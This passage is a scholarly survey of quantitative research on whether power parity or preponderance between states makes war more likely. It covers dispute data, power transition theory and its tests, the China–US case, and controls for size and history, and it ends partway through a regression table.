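Geller (1993), in *Power Differentials and War in Rival Dyads*, did this for 456 militarized disputes between 1816 and 1986, all involving enduring rivals, meaning pairs of states that had clashed repeatedly over a long period. Such pairs account for a disproportionate amount of the conflict between states over the last two centuries. They also have unsettled issues by definition, so a lack of things to quarrel about cannot by itself explain a long peace between them.

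Earlier researchers had mostly treated each dispute as a separate event. Geller used a Markov chain, a model of a sequence in which the probability of each step depends on the step before it. This suits rivals because one crisis between two governments affects the next. Geller found that parity, and shifts towards parity, were about twice as likely to be associated with war as preponderance was. Geller's explanation, which is close to Blainey's, is that when two rivals are about equal, both can see a chance of using force successfully.

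Two qualifications matter here. Geller's result combines being equal with becoming equal, and power transition theorists consider the second more dangerous. It is also a comparison among disputes, which is different from the chance that a pair goes to war in a given year:

chance of war in a year = chance of a dispute in that year × chance that the dispute becomes a war

Suppose rivals at parity have a 20 percent chance of a dispute each year, and 10 percent of their disputes become wars. Their yearly risk of war is 2 percent. If rivals at preponderance have disputes just as often but only 5 percent of these become wars, their risk is 1 percent. But if bullying by the stronger rival raises the yearly chance of a dispute to 40 percent, their risk is 2 percent, the same as at parity. The doubling Geller found applies to the yearly risk of war only if disputes are about as common at parity and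 at preponderance.

Gibler's appendix lists pairs that had at least five disputes at a given level of relative strength, and some of these pairs were very unequal. The United States had nine disputes with Haiti and eight with Ecuador while it held 99 percent of the pair's combined capability, but the war list shows no war between the United States and either country. Syria and Israel had eight disputes while they were almost exactly equal, and they fought several wars. These are selected examples, but they fit Geller's finding that disputes are less likely to escalate under preponderance.

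*Power Parity, Preponderance, and War between Great Powers, 1816-1989* (Moul 2003) covers only great powers already in dispute with each other. Moul thought that researchers had reduced the theories about parity and preponderance to little more than the question of whether equal power scores go with war or with peace. Moul also thought the evidence on this question was poor because researchers had ignored several factors that are important in both theories.

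Moul objects that researchers had mixed balances of power with "balances of terror", in which nuclear weapons deter both sides whatever their other resources. According to Gibler's appendix, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union had at least 14 disputes in years when the stronger of them held only 54 or 55 percent of their combined capability. None became a war. In an ordinary test, these disputes count as evidence that parity keeps the peace, although many people would credit nuclear weapons.

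Moul also objected that the tests overlooked geography, alliances and what Moul calls political incapacity. Two great powers on different continents may have equal capabilities but be unable to reach each other. A government facing a revolution may control very little of the steel and manpower that COW records for its country. A great power deciding whether to fight in 1914 had to consider the strength of two coalitions, so the ratio between any two members was of limited use. Moul corrected for these problems and concluded that there was "very strong" evidence that approximate parity encouraged war.

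The corrections make sense, but there have been only about ten wars between great powers since 1816, so a few judgements about which states were incapacitated or which allies to count could change the result substantially. Moul's sample also provides little evidence about extreme inequality, because most great powers have been within a ten-to-one power ratio of each other. It does provide evidence that near-equal great powers are more likely to fight than moderately unequal ones, which seems to conflict with Weede's claim that moderate inequality does little to prevent war. Both could be right if great powers behave differently from small Asian neighbours.

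### Most wars are unequal

Gibler (2017), in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, found no relationship between parity and the wars fought from 1816 to 2001. He credits Marc Hutchison with first pointing out that most wars are fought between unequal states and coalitions. The article's appendix sorts the wars by the stronger side's share of combined CINC scores. The table has 94 rows but covers 93 wars, because one of the wars Hungary fought in 1919 appears twice.

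Counting that war once, 34 wars had a ratio below three to one, 32 were between three and ten to one, and 27 were above ten to one. The median ratio was about 4.6 to one, and only 20 of the 93 wars were below two to one. The table ranges from close matches such as the Franco-Prussian War, with a share of 0.527, to lopsided ones such as the Soviet attack on Finland in 1939, with a share of 0.987, or about 76 to one.

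The most unequal war on the list is the invasion of Afghanistan in 2001. The American-led side had a share of 0.994, or a ratio of about 166 to one. Because the table rounds shares to three decimal places, the true ratio could be between about 153 and 181 to one. The war over Kosovo in 1999 is next, at about 142 to one. No war on the list has a ratio of 200 to one or more, although many pairs in the data are far more unequal than that.

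These ratios compare whole sides. The Vietnam War has a ratio of 0.983 because the United States fought alongside South Vietnam. Comparing North Vietnam with South Vietnam alone would give a ratio much nearer to parity. The Second World War counts as a single entry, with a ratio of 0.663, but a study of pairs would split it into many.

Nearly two-thirds of the wars were at power ratios of three to one or more, but that share depends on how many pairs are that unequal as well as on how often they fight. Similarly, most drivers who have accidents are sober because most drivers are sober. To compare the risks, a researcher has to divide the number of wars in each band of power ratios by the number of dyad-years in that band.

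Gibler's dispute analysis covers 650,557 dyad-years. The average pair is very unequal, with a stronger side's share of about 0.86, according to the appendix. The appendix does not divide the dyad-years into these bands, but a simple division that roughly matches the average puts a quarter of them below three to one, a quarter between three and ten to one, and half above ten to one.

| Capability ratio | Wars | Dyad-years (assumed split) | Wars per 100,000 dyad-years |
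|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3 to 1 | 34 | 162,500 | 21 |
| 3 to 1 up to 10 to 1 | 32 | 162,500 | 20 |
| Above 10 to 1 | 27 | 325,000 | 8 |

The two facts are therefore compatible. Most wars were between unequal states, but pairs above ten to one fought only about 40 percent as often as pairs near parity. With this split, the rate is almost the same in the first two bands and falls only in the third, as Weede's threshold would predict. This pattern is weak evidence for the threshold because the denominators are assumed.

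The lower war rate for pairs above ten to one depends less on the assumption. These pairs account for 27 wars, or 29 percent of the total, so their rate is below average if they make up more than 29 percent of the dyad-years. They very probably do, since the average share is 0.86.

The number of states also matters. The system had 23 states in 1816, which form 253 pairs, and 191 in 2000, which form 18,145, so only about a sixth of Gibler's dyad-years fall before 1940. Yet 55 of the 93 wars began by then, counting the Second World War from 1939. The rate was about 51 wars per 100,000 dyad-years up to 1939 and about 7 afterwards. Many of the states that joined later were small, so the later period may also contain a larger proportion of lopsided pairs. If so, pooling the two periods makes preponderance look more peaceful than it was in either period.

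Separating the periods gives a fairer comparison. Wars in which one side was more than ten times as powerful as the other made up 24 percent of all wars up to 1939 and 37 percent afterwards. Pairs this lopsided had a below-average war rate in the later period only if they accounted for more than 37 percent of its dyad-years. They probably did, but by a smaller margin than in the pooled figures.

Distance causes a larger problem, because only 399 of the 21,275 pairs in one of Gibler's tables share a land border. The stronger state's share of the pair's combined power averages about 0.80 among these neighbours, or four to one, and 0.86 among the rest, or about six to one. The lopsided bands therefore contain a disproportionate number of distant pairs, such as Paraguay and Laos, and of pairs that include one of the small island states that rarely have disputes.

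To see how much this could matter, suppose that 300,000 of the 325,000 dyad-years above ten to one belong to pairs that are too far apart to fight, and that the same is true of 130,000 of the 162,500 below three to one. If all the wars came from the remaining pairs, the rates would be as follows:

- Above ten to one: 27 wars in 25,000 dyad-years, or 108 per 100,000.
- Below three to one: 34 wars in 32,500 dyad-years, or 105 per 100,000.

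The difference in war rates would then disappear. These numbers are invented, and distance does not rule out war when one side is a major power, as the French expedition to Mexico in 1862 shows. But lopsided pairs as a whole can have a low war rate even if those that can reach each other fight at an ordinary rate. Gibler goes further and argues that the link between parity and disputes is a by-product of where and when states entered the international system.

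The count also depends on the measure. The same table gives each side's share of military spending, and on that measure 49 of the 89 rows with a figure are above ten to one, instead of 27 of 94. However, 20 of those 49 have a recorded share of exactly 1.000. One is the 1947 war between India and Pakistan, and Pakistan certainly had an army to pay for, so many of these figures probably reflect gaps in the data. Without those 20 rows, 29 of 69 are still above ten to one. The peaceful pairs would need sorting by spending too, and many of them would also move into the top band, so the higher count does not show that preponderance is more dangerous when measured by spending.

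### How large the difference is

With the split used above, a pair with a power ratio below three to one has about a 1.0 percent chance of going to war in fifty years, and a pair above ten to one has about a 0.4 percent chance. The first risk is two and a half times the second, but the difference is only about six wars per thousand pairs over fifty years. The difference would be smaller at the rates seen since 1939. Counting every pair of opponents in the world wars separately would raise the figures somewhat.

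The effect on disputes appears to be weaker. In the simplest model in Gibler's appendix that adjusts capability for distance, the coefficient on the stronger side's share is −0.304. Going from parity to a ten-to-one advantage raises that share by 0.409, which multiplies the odds of a dispute by about 0.88 (e^−0.124). A chance of 1 in 1,000 becomes about 0.88 in 1,000. The estimate is also no longer statistically significant when Gibler controls for a few unusual pairs, small islands or region.

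If preponderance reduces the frequency of disputes to 0.88 of its level at parity and, as Geller's result suggests, halves the chance that a dispute becomes a war, the risk of war falls to 0.44 of its level at parity. This is close to the figure of about 0.4 from the table above. The agreement is partly luck, since Geller studied only rivals and the table rests on an assumed split, but it suggests that relative strength affects whether a dispute escalates more than whether one begins.

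An average over all pairs also hides the cases that governments worry about. Beck, King and Zeng suggest in *Improving Quantitative Studies of International Conflict* that the causes of conflict have tiny effects for the vast majority of pairs but large and stable effects where conflict is already likely. This is partly because the same proportional cut removes more risk when the risk is high to begin with. If two hostile neighbours had a 1 percent annual risk of war at parity, and a ten-to-one advantage cut it to 0.4 percent, the same proportion as before, their chance of at least one war in fifty years would fall from 39 percent to 18 percent. The same proportional cut would make no practical difference for Paraguay and Laos.

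## Power transition theory and its tests

The war rates compared so far depend only on two states' relative strength in a given year. They don't distinguish states that have been equal for a century from states that are equal now because one, half as strong as the other twenty years ago, has been catching up and is still gaining. Organski argued in *World Politics* (1958) that great wars come when a rising state that dislikes the international order catches up with the state that leads it. He and Jacek Kugler tested this argument, which political scientists call power transition theory, in *The War Ledger* (1980).

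### From uneven growth to war

Power transition theory begins with a dominant state, such as Britain in the nineteenth century or the United States since 1945. According to Greve and Levy's (2017) summary in *Power Transitions, Status Dissatisfaction, and War*, the dominant state sets up institutions and rules that serve its own interests and keep the system stable. States that like this order support it and benefit from doing so, while others dislike it but are too weak to change it.

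Growth upsets this arrangement because countries industrialise at different times and speeds. A fast-growing country that likes the order may pass the dominant state without a war, but one that dislikes it eventually becomes strong enough to challenge the order. The probability of a major war peaks as the challenger's power approaches the dominant state's. The challenger fights to rewrite the rules so that its benefits match its new strength.

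Most power transition theorists define power as population times GDP per head times political capacity, meaning a government's ability to use its country's resources. Population times GDP per head is GDP, so their measure is GDP adjusted for political capacity. This suits a theory in which strength comes from development at home, but two states near parity on this measure may be far from parity on CINC.

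Parity, overtaking and dissatisfaction are separate conditions in this argument. Parity means that the challenger has at least 80 percent of the dominant state's power, so the ratio between them is at most 1.25 to one. That is much stricter than the band below three to one used for the war rates above. Overtaking happens when one state passes the other in power. A state of any size can be dissatisfied with the existing order.

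If a challenger's power grows 3 percent a year relative to the dominant state's, it takes about seven and a half years to rise from 80 percent of the leader's power to 100 percent. It takes about as long again for the old leader to fall to 80 percent of the challenger's power. Parity therefore lasts about fifteen years, with the overtaking in the middle. If the challenger stalls at 90 percent, the two states can stay at parity for decades without an overtaking.

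In some versions of the theory, parity and dissatisfaction are necessary for a major war, while in others they only make one much more likely. One clear case of a major war without parity would refute the strict version, but testing the looser version requires comparing how often major wars occur with and without these conditions.

The theory is weakest on who starts the war and when. Organski's followers expect the challenger to attack, but Greve and Levy point out that a challenger which attacks before overtaking will probably lose, so it has reason to wait. The declining state has the opposite incentive, to fight a preventive war while it is still ahead. In *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*, DiCicco and Levy (1999) assessed the research programme using the philosopher Imre Lakatos's test of whether changes to a theory produce new testable predictions or merely protect it from contrary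 evidence. They found that the programme had generally progressed, but saw signs of degeneration in how it dealt with when wars begin, who starts them and what mechanisms lie behind them.

### Organski and Kugler's twenty cases

Kugler and Organski tabulated their main result in the 1989 chapter *The Power Transition: A Retrospective and Prospective Evaluation*. The cases are pairs of leading states observed over periods of about twenty years.

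| Relative power | Cases | Major wars |
|---|---|---|
| Preponderance | 4 | 0 |
| Parity, no overtaking | 6 | 0 |
| Parity with overtaking | 10 | 5 |

All five wars fall in the last row, and half the cases in that row stayed peaceful. With only twenty cases, chance could easily leave the four preponderance cases without a war. If relative power had no effect on war, this would happen about 28 percent of the time, in 4,368 of the 15,504 ways to place five wars among twenty cases. All five wars would land in the ten overtaking cases only about 1.6 percent of the time, in 252 of those ways.

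The table is therefore weak evidence that preponderance keeps the peace and much better evidence that overtaking is dangerous. But the 1.6 percent figure is low partly because no wars occurred in the preponderance cases. Among the sixteen parity cases alone, the probability that all five wars would fall by chance in the ten with overtaking is 252 / 4,368, or about 5.8 percent. So the evidence that overtaking raises the risk of war beyond parity alone is suggestive but just misses the usual 5 percent threshold.

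These figures also assume that the cases are independent, which they are not, because one world war can supply several warring pairs and one state can appear in several pairs at once. If the five war cases reflected only three separate decisions to fight, a comparable calculation with three wars would give about 10 percent instead of 1.6 percent.

Organski and Kugler found a significant relation between overtaking and war among contenders, the few states strong enough to compete for leadership, but not among all pairs of major powers. The theory would predict this if only contenders fight over the international order. However, the result rests on a small group of states that the researchers had to select.

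### Overtaking among the major powers

In *Power Transitions as a Cause of War*, Houweling and Siccama (1988) raised serious objections to Organski and Kugler's test procedure. They repeated the analysis with a different dataset, compiled by Charles Doran and Wes Parsons, and a test they considered more appropriate. Overtaking was now significantly related to war among all the major powers as well as among the three or four strongest.

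Houweling and Siccama (1992), in *Escalation to world war*, give the full counts. They divided 1816–1975 into eight periods, most of them about twenty years long, and listed every pair of major powers in each. They called a pair unequal if its capability shares differed by 20 percent or more in any year with data, and put it in the overtaking group if one state passed the other during the period. They then recorded whether the two states fought each other.

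| Pairs that went to war | Unequal | Roughly equal, no overtaking | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All major powers | 17 of 75 (23%) | 4 of 18 (22%) | 12 of 26 (46%) |
| Three or four strongest | 2 of 12 (17%) | 1 of 7 (14%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |

Houweling and Siccama found that roughly equal pairs of states without an overtaking fought about as often as unequal pairs, while pairs with an overtaking fought about twice as often as either. When they narrowed the definition of equality to a 10 percent difference, only one of the ten equal pairs without an overtaking went to war. This suggests that some of the danger other studies attribute to parity comes from overtaking, which can happen only when two states are close in power.

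However, the table contains almost no information about preponderance. It counts two major powers as unequal even if one is only 30 percent stronger, although neither school would expect a lead that small to make much difference. The table shows that overtaking is more dangerous than a modest gap, but it doesn't show how dangerous a gap of ten to one is.

Chance would not easily produce the result for the strongest states. If the 11 warring pairs were distributed at random among the 36, at least 8 would be among the 17 overtaking pairs about 4.7 percent of the time. But these pairs overlap as much as Organski and Kugler's do. Houweling and Siccama report significance tests only for comparison with other studies, since they examined every major power and not a sample.

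The long periods cause a more serious problem. If two states fought in the third year of a period and one overtook the other in the fifteenth, they would count as an overtaking pair with a war, even though the war came first. Houweling and Siccama call their design "rather primitive" in this respect and note that no general theory specifies how soon a war should follow a transition.

The Franco-Prussian War shows why it matters whether the transition or the war came first. Houweling and Siccama list both France and Germany in 1856–1875 among the states that had a transition and fought a major power. But in 1870 the Prussian-led confederation had about 30 million people, compared with France's 38 million. After the war, the new German Empire had about 41 million and France had 36 million. Germany overtook France at least partly because of the war.

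One of Houweling and Siccama's coding rules may also have added to the number of successes. When a state joins the list of major powers with a higher score than existing members, they treat it as having overtaken those members, as with China in 1950. Chinese troops began fighting American and British forces in Korea that autumn, and all three countries appear among those with both a transition and a war in 1946–1965. China counted as overtaking other states in this case because it joined the list, not because it had grown rapidly.

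Houweling and Siccama also compared overtaking with Doran's rival idea that states become involved in war at critical points in their own rise and decline: the peak, the lowest point and the points where growth begins to speed up or slow down. Among the strongest states, 11 of the 20 cases with a critical point involved a war, compared with none of the 16 without one. A split this large would occur by chance only about 0.03 percent of the time, which makes critical points a better predictor than overtaking in these data. But finding these points requires fitting a curve to a state's whole trajectory, so some of this accuracy may be hindsight.

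### Allies, and why some wars spread

Organski confined the theory to the industrial age. Before then, he thought, states could not grow fast enough at home to upset the ranking, and once every state had industrialised, sudden shifts would become rare again. Kim (1992) dropped this restriction in *Power Transitions and Great Power War from Westphalia to Waterloo* and tested the theory on 1648–1815. A state in that period could still catch up by gaining allies, so Kim added allies' support to each rival's own capability. Kim counted states with similar alliance patterns as allies, even if they had no treaty with each other.

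Kim found that war was most likely when the challenger and its supporters had caught up with the dominant power. The coefficient on the ratio of the weaker side's capability to the stronger side's was 3.139. Moving from the lowest ratio in the data, 0.15, to equality raises the probability of war by

1 / (1 + e^(−3.139)) − 1 / (1 + e^(−0.15 × 3.139)) = 0.96 − 0.62 = 0.34

The starting probability of 0.62 is very high for two states with a power ratio of almost seven to one. The calculation sets every other term in the equation to zero, so 0.62 is not the risk of any actual pair. The change in the odds, a rise of about fourteenfold, applies to other starting probabilities too. A pair with a 5 percent chance of war at a ratio of 0.15 would have a 43 percent chance at equality.

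That is a large effect, but the data behind it are limited. Kim had to build a new capability index from army size, population and sea power. Kim's list of great powers omits Austria, Prussia, Sweden and the Ottoman Empire, partly because naval data for them were not readily available. Kim also warns that the ten pairs for 1800–1815 did not act independently, and describes the significance tests as a rough guide to the strength of the relations.

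Kim's result concerns equality between two sides, so it is closer to the ordinary parity argument than to Organski's argument about overtaking. It does not necessarily conflict with Houweling and Siccama's finding that equality alone made no difference. They compared single states, and two states equal on their own may be very unequal once their allies join in.

In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Kim and Morrow (1992) modelled the choice facing a rising state and a declining one as the balance of power between them changes. In their model, the rising state is more willing to fight if it tolerates risk, gains little from the status quo and expects to lose little in a war. Their statistical analysis showed that a measure of capability has to include support from allies. A declining state tends to look for such support, so the real transition may come years after the rising state overtakes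 it in population and industry.

Kim and Morrow nevertheless reject much of Organski's explanation. They argue that a predictable shift in power should have the same effect on a rising state's demands whether it brings the state to 70, 100 or 130 percent of its rival's capability, so parity should have no special effect. They also doubt that grievances build up until they cause a great war. If both governments can foresee the shift, the declining one can make concessions along the way, and neither will start a war that it expects to be long and bloody.

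They conclude that power transitions cause small wars, a few of which become general wars because other states join. The First World War began with Austria-Hungary's attack on Serbia, and the Second with Germany's attack on Poland. General wars also tend to last a long time because adding allies evens out the two sides, fighting on several fronts makes it unlikely that one side wins everywhere, and no strong outsider remains to end the war by threatening to intervene.

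In a related explanation, Houweling and Siccama suggest that a war between two major powers grows into a world war when capability is spread unusually evenly among all the major powers, because no state is then strong enough to stop it. Britain's share of capability was lower in 1914 and 1939 than at any earlier time since 1816. In 1875 Britain and Russia warned Bismarck against further expansion at France's expense, but in July 1914 Britain waited.

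If this is right, the number of major wars depends on both how likely wars are to start and how likely they are to spread. Overtaking may mainly affect whether two states start fighting, while alliances and the wider balance of power affect how many others join. Five major wars are too few to separate these effects.

### Smaller states and local orders

Only a handful of states have ever been able to compete for world leadership, so the original theory will never have many cases to test it on. *Toward A General Understanding of Parity and War* addresses this with Lemke's multiple hierarchy model, which treats the world as a set of local hierarchies as well as a global one. Argentina and Chile, for example, could have fought over which of them would lead in southern South America, though never over the rules of world trade. Each local hierarchy has its own dominant state, and a neighbour that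 catches up with it may challenge it.

*Power parity, commitment to change, and war* (1996), by Lemke and Suzanne Werner, tested this version on contenders among the major powers and on a subset of minor powers. It combined parity, which gives a challenger the opportunity to fight, with a measure of the challenger's willingness to fight. Lemke and Werner measured willingness by whether the challenger's extraordinary military buildup exceeded the dominant state's. They found that war was significantly more likely at parity and also when the challenger was arming faster, and they report strong support for the theory in both groups of states.

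This extension brings the theory closer to the tests of ordinary pairs described earlier, and DiCicco and Levy single it out as real progress because it produced new predictions. The evidence on willingness is harder to interpret. A government that has decided on war will usually arm first, so the buildup may be an early stage of the war rather than an independent cause. A challenger with a fast-growing economy may also expand its army quickly without particularly wanting to change the order.

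### How researchers measure dissatisfaction

No dataset directly records a state's satisfaction. Greve and Levy define dissatisfaction mainly as a gap between the benefits a state receives and those its leaders think it deserves, together with dislike of the rules that distribute those benefits. They argue that none of the usual indicators measures this gap adequately.

The most common indicator compares alliances. A researcher lists which other states each of the two is allied with and calculates how closely the lists agree. With only two categories, allied or not, Kim's measure of agreement, Kendall's tau-b, reduces to

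(ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

where a is the number of other states allied with both, b with the first only, c with the second only and d with neither. Suppose that among ten other states, two are allied with both, two with the first only, one with the second only and five with neither. The score is (10 − 2) / √(4 × 6 × 3 × 7), or about 0.36, on a scale from −1 to 1. A high score between a challenger and the dominant state suggests that the challenger shares its interests and so accepts its order.

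A low score is harder to interpret, since states with strong common interests may not need a treaty. The United States had no formal alliances in 1900, so researchers cannot tell from its alliances whether it was content with an order led by Britain. Allies also may not be especially peaceful. Oneal and Russett (2001), in *Causes of Peace*, studied nearly 10,000 pairs of states from 1885 to 1992 and found that allied states were no less prone to conflict than unallied ones, after allowing for trade, democracy and other influences.

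Military buildups are also a flawed measure of dissatisfaction, because a satisfied state will arm too if its rival does. Some researchers use interest rates instead, reasoning that a state which can borrow only at high cost will resent the system that keeps its development slow. But lenders also raise their rates when they expect a war, and a war can threaten a satisfied state as easily as a dissatisfied one. Britain, for example, liked the existing order and fought for it in 1914 and 1939, although Organski and Kugler claimed that satisfied powers do not fight.

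Greve and Levy therefore recommend case studies that examine what leaders said and wanted, and provide one on the 1894–1895 war between China and Japan. Japan resented its place in an East Asian order centred on China, feared Chinese control of Korea and hoped that Western governments would recognise it as a great power. It had gone through several earlier crises without fighting, and decided on war only after reaching parity with China. Those crises make the case useful because they gave Japan opportunities for war, which it already had motives to fight, before it reached parity. The case fits the claim that parity is necessary for war when power is shifting, but one well-chosen war cannot show how often dissatisfied states at parity remain at peace.

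These difficulties leave dissatisfaction as the least tested part of the theory. Most of the statistical support concerns parity and overtaking.

### Lebow and Valentino's critique

Lebow and Valentino (2009), in *Lost in transition*, found little support for any of the theory's main claims. They argue that no state has ever been dominant in Organski's sense of being able, for an extended period, to arrange the international system to suit itself at the expense of the other major powers. Power transitions are rare, seldom result from differences in economic growth, and have mostly been peaceful. When a transition and a war occur together, the war has more often caused the transition. They add that rising and dominant powers seldom fight each other, and that when they do, neither side is mainly trying to defend or revise the international order.

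Overtaking can be an important risk factor for war even if most transitions are peaceful, so the peaceful cases are weaker evidence against power transition theory than they seem. In Houweling and Siccama's data, 14 of the 26 pairs in which one state overtook the other stayed at peace, but these pairs still went to war at twice the usual rate.

Power transition theorists also explain the peaceful cases, by saying that the rising state was satisfied. The standard example is the United States, which passed Britain around the end of the nineteenth century. Britain settled disputes over Venezuela, the Yukon and Central America largely by making concessions, and American hostility faded. Satisfaction is a reasonable explanation of that case, but if researchers infer it from the absence of war, no peaceful transition could ever count against the theory. They need a measure of satisfaction that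 they can apply before knowing the outcome.

The rarity of transitions is a fair objection to the original theory. Lemke's use of local hierarchies adds many more cases, but it turns a theory of great wars into a theory of regional ones. The objection about dominance is more serious, because if no state has ever run the international order, resentment of that order cannot explain much. The counts of wars would still hold, since they record only which states overtook others and which fought, but they would need a different explanation.

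The most damaging objection to the statistical tests is that wars cause transitions rather than result from them, since this could produce the same tables. Tests that use twenty-year periods cannot rule this out. A better test would date each overtaking to the year and use only capability figures from before the war, but many of the annual figures are estimates.

Lebow's evidence on motives is more ambiguous. In *The Past and Future of War*, Lebow uses a dataset of wars since 1648 to argue that rising, great and dominant powers fight far more often for standing than for security or material gain, and concludes that power transition theory has no empirical support. Greve and Levy treat a desire for higher standing as a central part of dissatisfaction, so many of the same wars would support their version of the theory. But most rising states want more recognition, so that desire cannot explain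 why only some of them go to war.

An article in the Washington Monthly (2016) attributes the largest European wars to states that were already very strong. It argues that Philip II of Spain, Louis XIV, Napoleon and Germany under the Kaiser and Hitler all tried to dominate the continent, although each benefited from the existing economic arrangements at least as much as any other state, and that a coalition stopped each of them. This reading favours the balance-of-power school, since the danger came from states near the top seeking more power. The German cases can also support power transition theory, however, because Houweling and Siccama's data show Germany passing Britain before both world wars.

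### China and the United States

The rise of China has revived interest in the theory. Organski predicted that rise in 1958, but Kim and Gates (2015) point out in *Power Transition Theory and the Rise of China* that he was cautious about predicting a great war between China and the United States.

Even the date of the transition is uncertain. By CINC, China passed the United States in the 1990s. Moyer, Meisel and Matthews (2022), in *Measuring and Forecasting the Rise of China*, built a broader index and projected that China would pass the United States before 2060 in 26 of 29 scenarios, most often in the early 2040s. Dates half a century apart are of little use for testing whether a war came before or after an overtaking. Indra de Soysa, John Oneal and Yong-Hee Park had already taken up this problem in 1997 by testing the theory with alternative measures of national capability.

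Artificial intelligence could move the date again. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026) argues that the theory is well suited to analysing AI because AI affects the demographic, economic and political capacities that the theory treats as the sources of power. The paper's argument is conceptual, and it does not test it.

In the working paper *Testing Power Transition Theory Using Time Series Trends*, Plithides and Tsai (2022) examined whether parity affected China's behaviour. They took 26,564 Chinese actions towards the United States between January 1994 and January 2022 from a database that software compiles from news reports. Each action has a score from −10, for the threat or use of military force, to 10, for a peace agreement. Plithides and Tsai averaged the scores by week and looked for a break in the trend. They found that Chinese actions became significantly more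 hostile in 2017, the year China reached 80 percent of American power by their measure.

That measure is the average of two versions of GDP, one at market exchange rates and one adjusted for prices. At market exchange rates, China's GDP in 2017 was only about 63 percent of America's, and with the price adjustment it had passed 80 percent several years earlier. The match between the break and parity depends on averaging the two. A new American president also took office in January 2017, and a trade war began the following year. Plithides and Tsai checked whether American misperceptions of China's actions could explain the change and found no evidence for this, but a single break in one relationship cannot show whether parity or other events at the time caused it. They also measured hostility, which may never lead to war.

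Wan (2026), in *Thucydides' Trap or Alliance Trap?*, emphasizes alliances rather than the transition, arguing that the United States has weakened its alliances and China has avoided binding ones, so each is less likely to be drawn into a war on behalf of an ally. This fits Kim and Morrow's view that great wars grow out of smaller ones when other states join. But weaker alliances could also make a small war more likely to start, if a government doubts that its opponent's allies will help.

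## Whether the pattern survives controls for size, distance and rivalry

Evenly matched pairs of states could fight more often than lopsided ones even if relative power had no effect on war. Neighbours, for example, fight far more often than distant states and also tend to be more equal in strength. Researchers try to rule out such explanations by comparing pairs that are alike in other respects, such as size, distance from each other and history. The link between parity and conflict weakens in most of these comparisons, though some of them may remove part of a real effect.

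### Size

A pair of large states and a pair of small states can have the same capability ratio. The United States and the Soviet Union had a ratio close to one for part of the Cold War, and so did Myanmar and Thailand. Crisher (2014), in *Inequality Amid Equality*, objects that studies of parity implicitly treat all balanced pairs alike, and argues that whether a pair fights depends on how uncertain the two states are about the costs of fighting.

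Hegre (2008), in *Gravitating toward War*, focuses mainly on country size. Larger and more powerful countries are better able to fight and have stronger incentives to do so. Hegre borrows the gravity model from George Zipf, who used it for social interactions in general. In the model's best-known form, trade between two countries is proportional to the product of their sizes divided by the distance between them. Hegre argues that size and distance are more strongly related to conflict than any other factor identified in studies of pairs of countries, and that most of these studies do not account for size properly.

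Hegre's results confirm that lopsided pairs are less prone to conflict. Yet when one country gains power and the other does not, the risk of conflict between them rises. These two findings seem to contradict each other, since a gain by the stronger state makes the pair more lopsided. A simple model shows how both can be true. Let S be the stronger state's capability and W the weaker state's:

ln(odds of conflict) = a + b(ln S + ln W) − c(ln S − ln W)

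The b term is the effect of the pair's combined size, and the c term is the effect of inequality. Both b and c are positive, so size raises the risk and inequality lowers it. Collecting the terms for each state gives

ln(odds of conflict) = a + (b − c) ln S + (b + c) ln W

A gain by the weaker state always raises the risk, because it makes the pair both larger and more equal. A gain by the stronger state makes the pair larger but less equal, so it raises the risk if b is larger than c. In terms of this model, Hegre found that b is larger than c.

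Suppose that b is 0.4 and c is 0.1 (invented values), and that two states start out equal. They can reach a ratio of ten to one in several ways:

| How the pair reaches ten to one | Odds of conflict, compared with before |
|---|---|
| One state grows tenfold | 2.0 times |
| One state shrinks to a tenth of its size | 0.32 times |
| One grows and the other shrinks, each by a factor of 3.2 | 0.79 times |

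The capability ratio is the same in all three cases, but the odds of conflict double in the first and fall by two-thirds in the second. A finding that "preponderance is peaceful" therefore does not show that a state makes conflict less likely by becoming preponderant. In this example, a state that grew tenfold would double its odds of conflict with every state that was already weaker.

Leaving size out of a regression can bias the estimated effect of the ratio in either direction. In all the pairs that include the United States in a given year, American capability is the same, so the ratio is higher only when the other state is smaller. A regression on the ratio alone would combine the effects of the ratio and of the other state's size, giving an estimate of −0.5, or −(b + c), instead of −0.1. Pairs of small states bias the estimate in the opposite direction, because many of them are evenly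 matched but, being small, rarely fight. Samples of "politically relevant" pairs leave out most of these, so they probably overstate how much preponderance itself reduces conflict.

*Trade Dependence or Size Dependence?* (Hegre, 2009) examines how size can also distort findings on whether trade prevents conflict. Large countries that are close together trade more and have more disputes, so a researcher who ignores size may misjudge the effect of trade.

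Estimates like Hegre's come largely from comparing large states with small ones, since few states have grown tenfold relative to the others. Large states differ from small ones in ways other than power, such as having more neighbours and more interests abroad. A small state that suddenly became powerful might not behave like one that had been large for a century.

### History

Gibler argues that parity and conflict go together because both result from how, when and where states entered the international system. In his explanation, relative power itself has no effect on conflict.

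The argument begins with the claim that states' capabilities are largely static. This fits India and Pakistan, where the stronger side held between 0.82 and 0.86 of their combined capability in each of their wars (1947, 1965, 1971 and 1999). But between China and Japan, the stronger side's share fell from 0.845 in their 1894 war to 0.687 in their 1937 war. Part of the apparent stability also comes from how the CINC score measures capability, since population makes up a third of it.

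States enter the system in geographic clusters. Eighteen states joined in 1960, most of them former African colonies, and thirteen in 1991, when the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia were breaking up. In Gibler's data, 105 of the 399 pairs of states that share a land border (26 percent) entered in the same year, compared with 3 percent of the pairs that don't share one. These figures count states that were already present when the data begin in 1816 as entering that year. Without the pairs that entered in 1816, the difference is still 19 percent to 2 percent.

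States that enter the state system together in the same region also tend to develop in similar ways, so they have similar capabilities. Among neighbours that entered in the same year, the stronger state's share of the pair's combined capabilities averages 0.750, a ratio of three to one. Among pairs that entered in different years and share no border, it averages 0.861, or about six to one. If capabilities then barely change, neighbours that start out fairly equal will stay that way.

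Neighbouring states that entered the international system in the same year also have more disputes. After allowing for region, Gibler estimates that a shared border multiplies the odds of a dispute by about 13, and that entering in the same year multiplies them by another 1.8. This is probably because new neighbours often have an unsettled border and have had little time to agree on anything else. Parity would then be common among pairs prone to disputes without causing those disputes.

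Gibler tested this with militarized disputes in about 650,000 dyad-years from 1816 to 2001. In the version that adjusts each state's capability for distance, he estimated a basic model and then added different controls. The last column below converts each coefficient into the odds of a dispute at a capability ratio of ten to one, relative to the odds at parity. A coefficient is usually considered statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error.

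| Added control | Coefficient on stronger side's share | Standard error | Odds at ten to one, compared with parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.304 | 0.150 | 0.88 |
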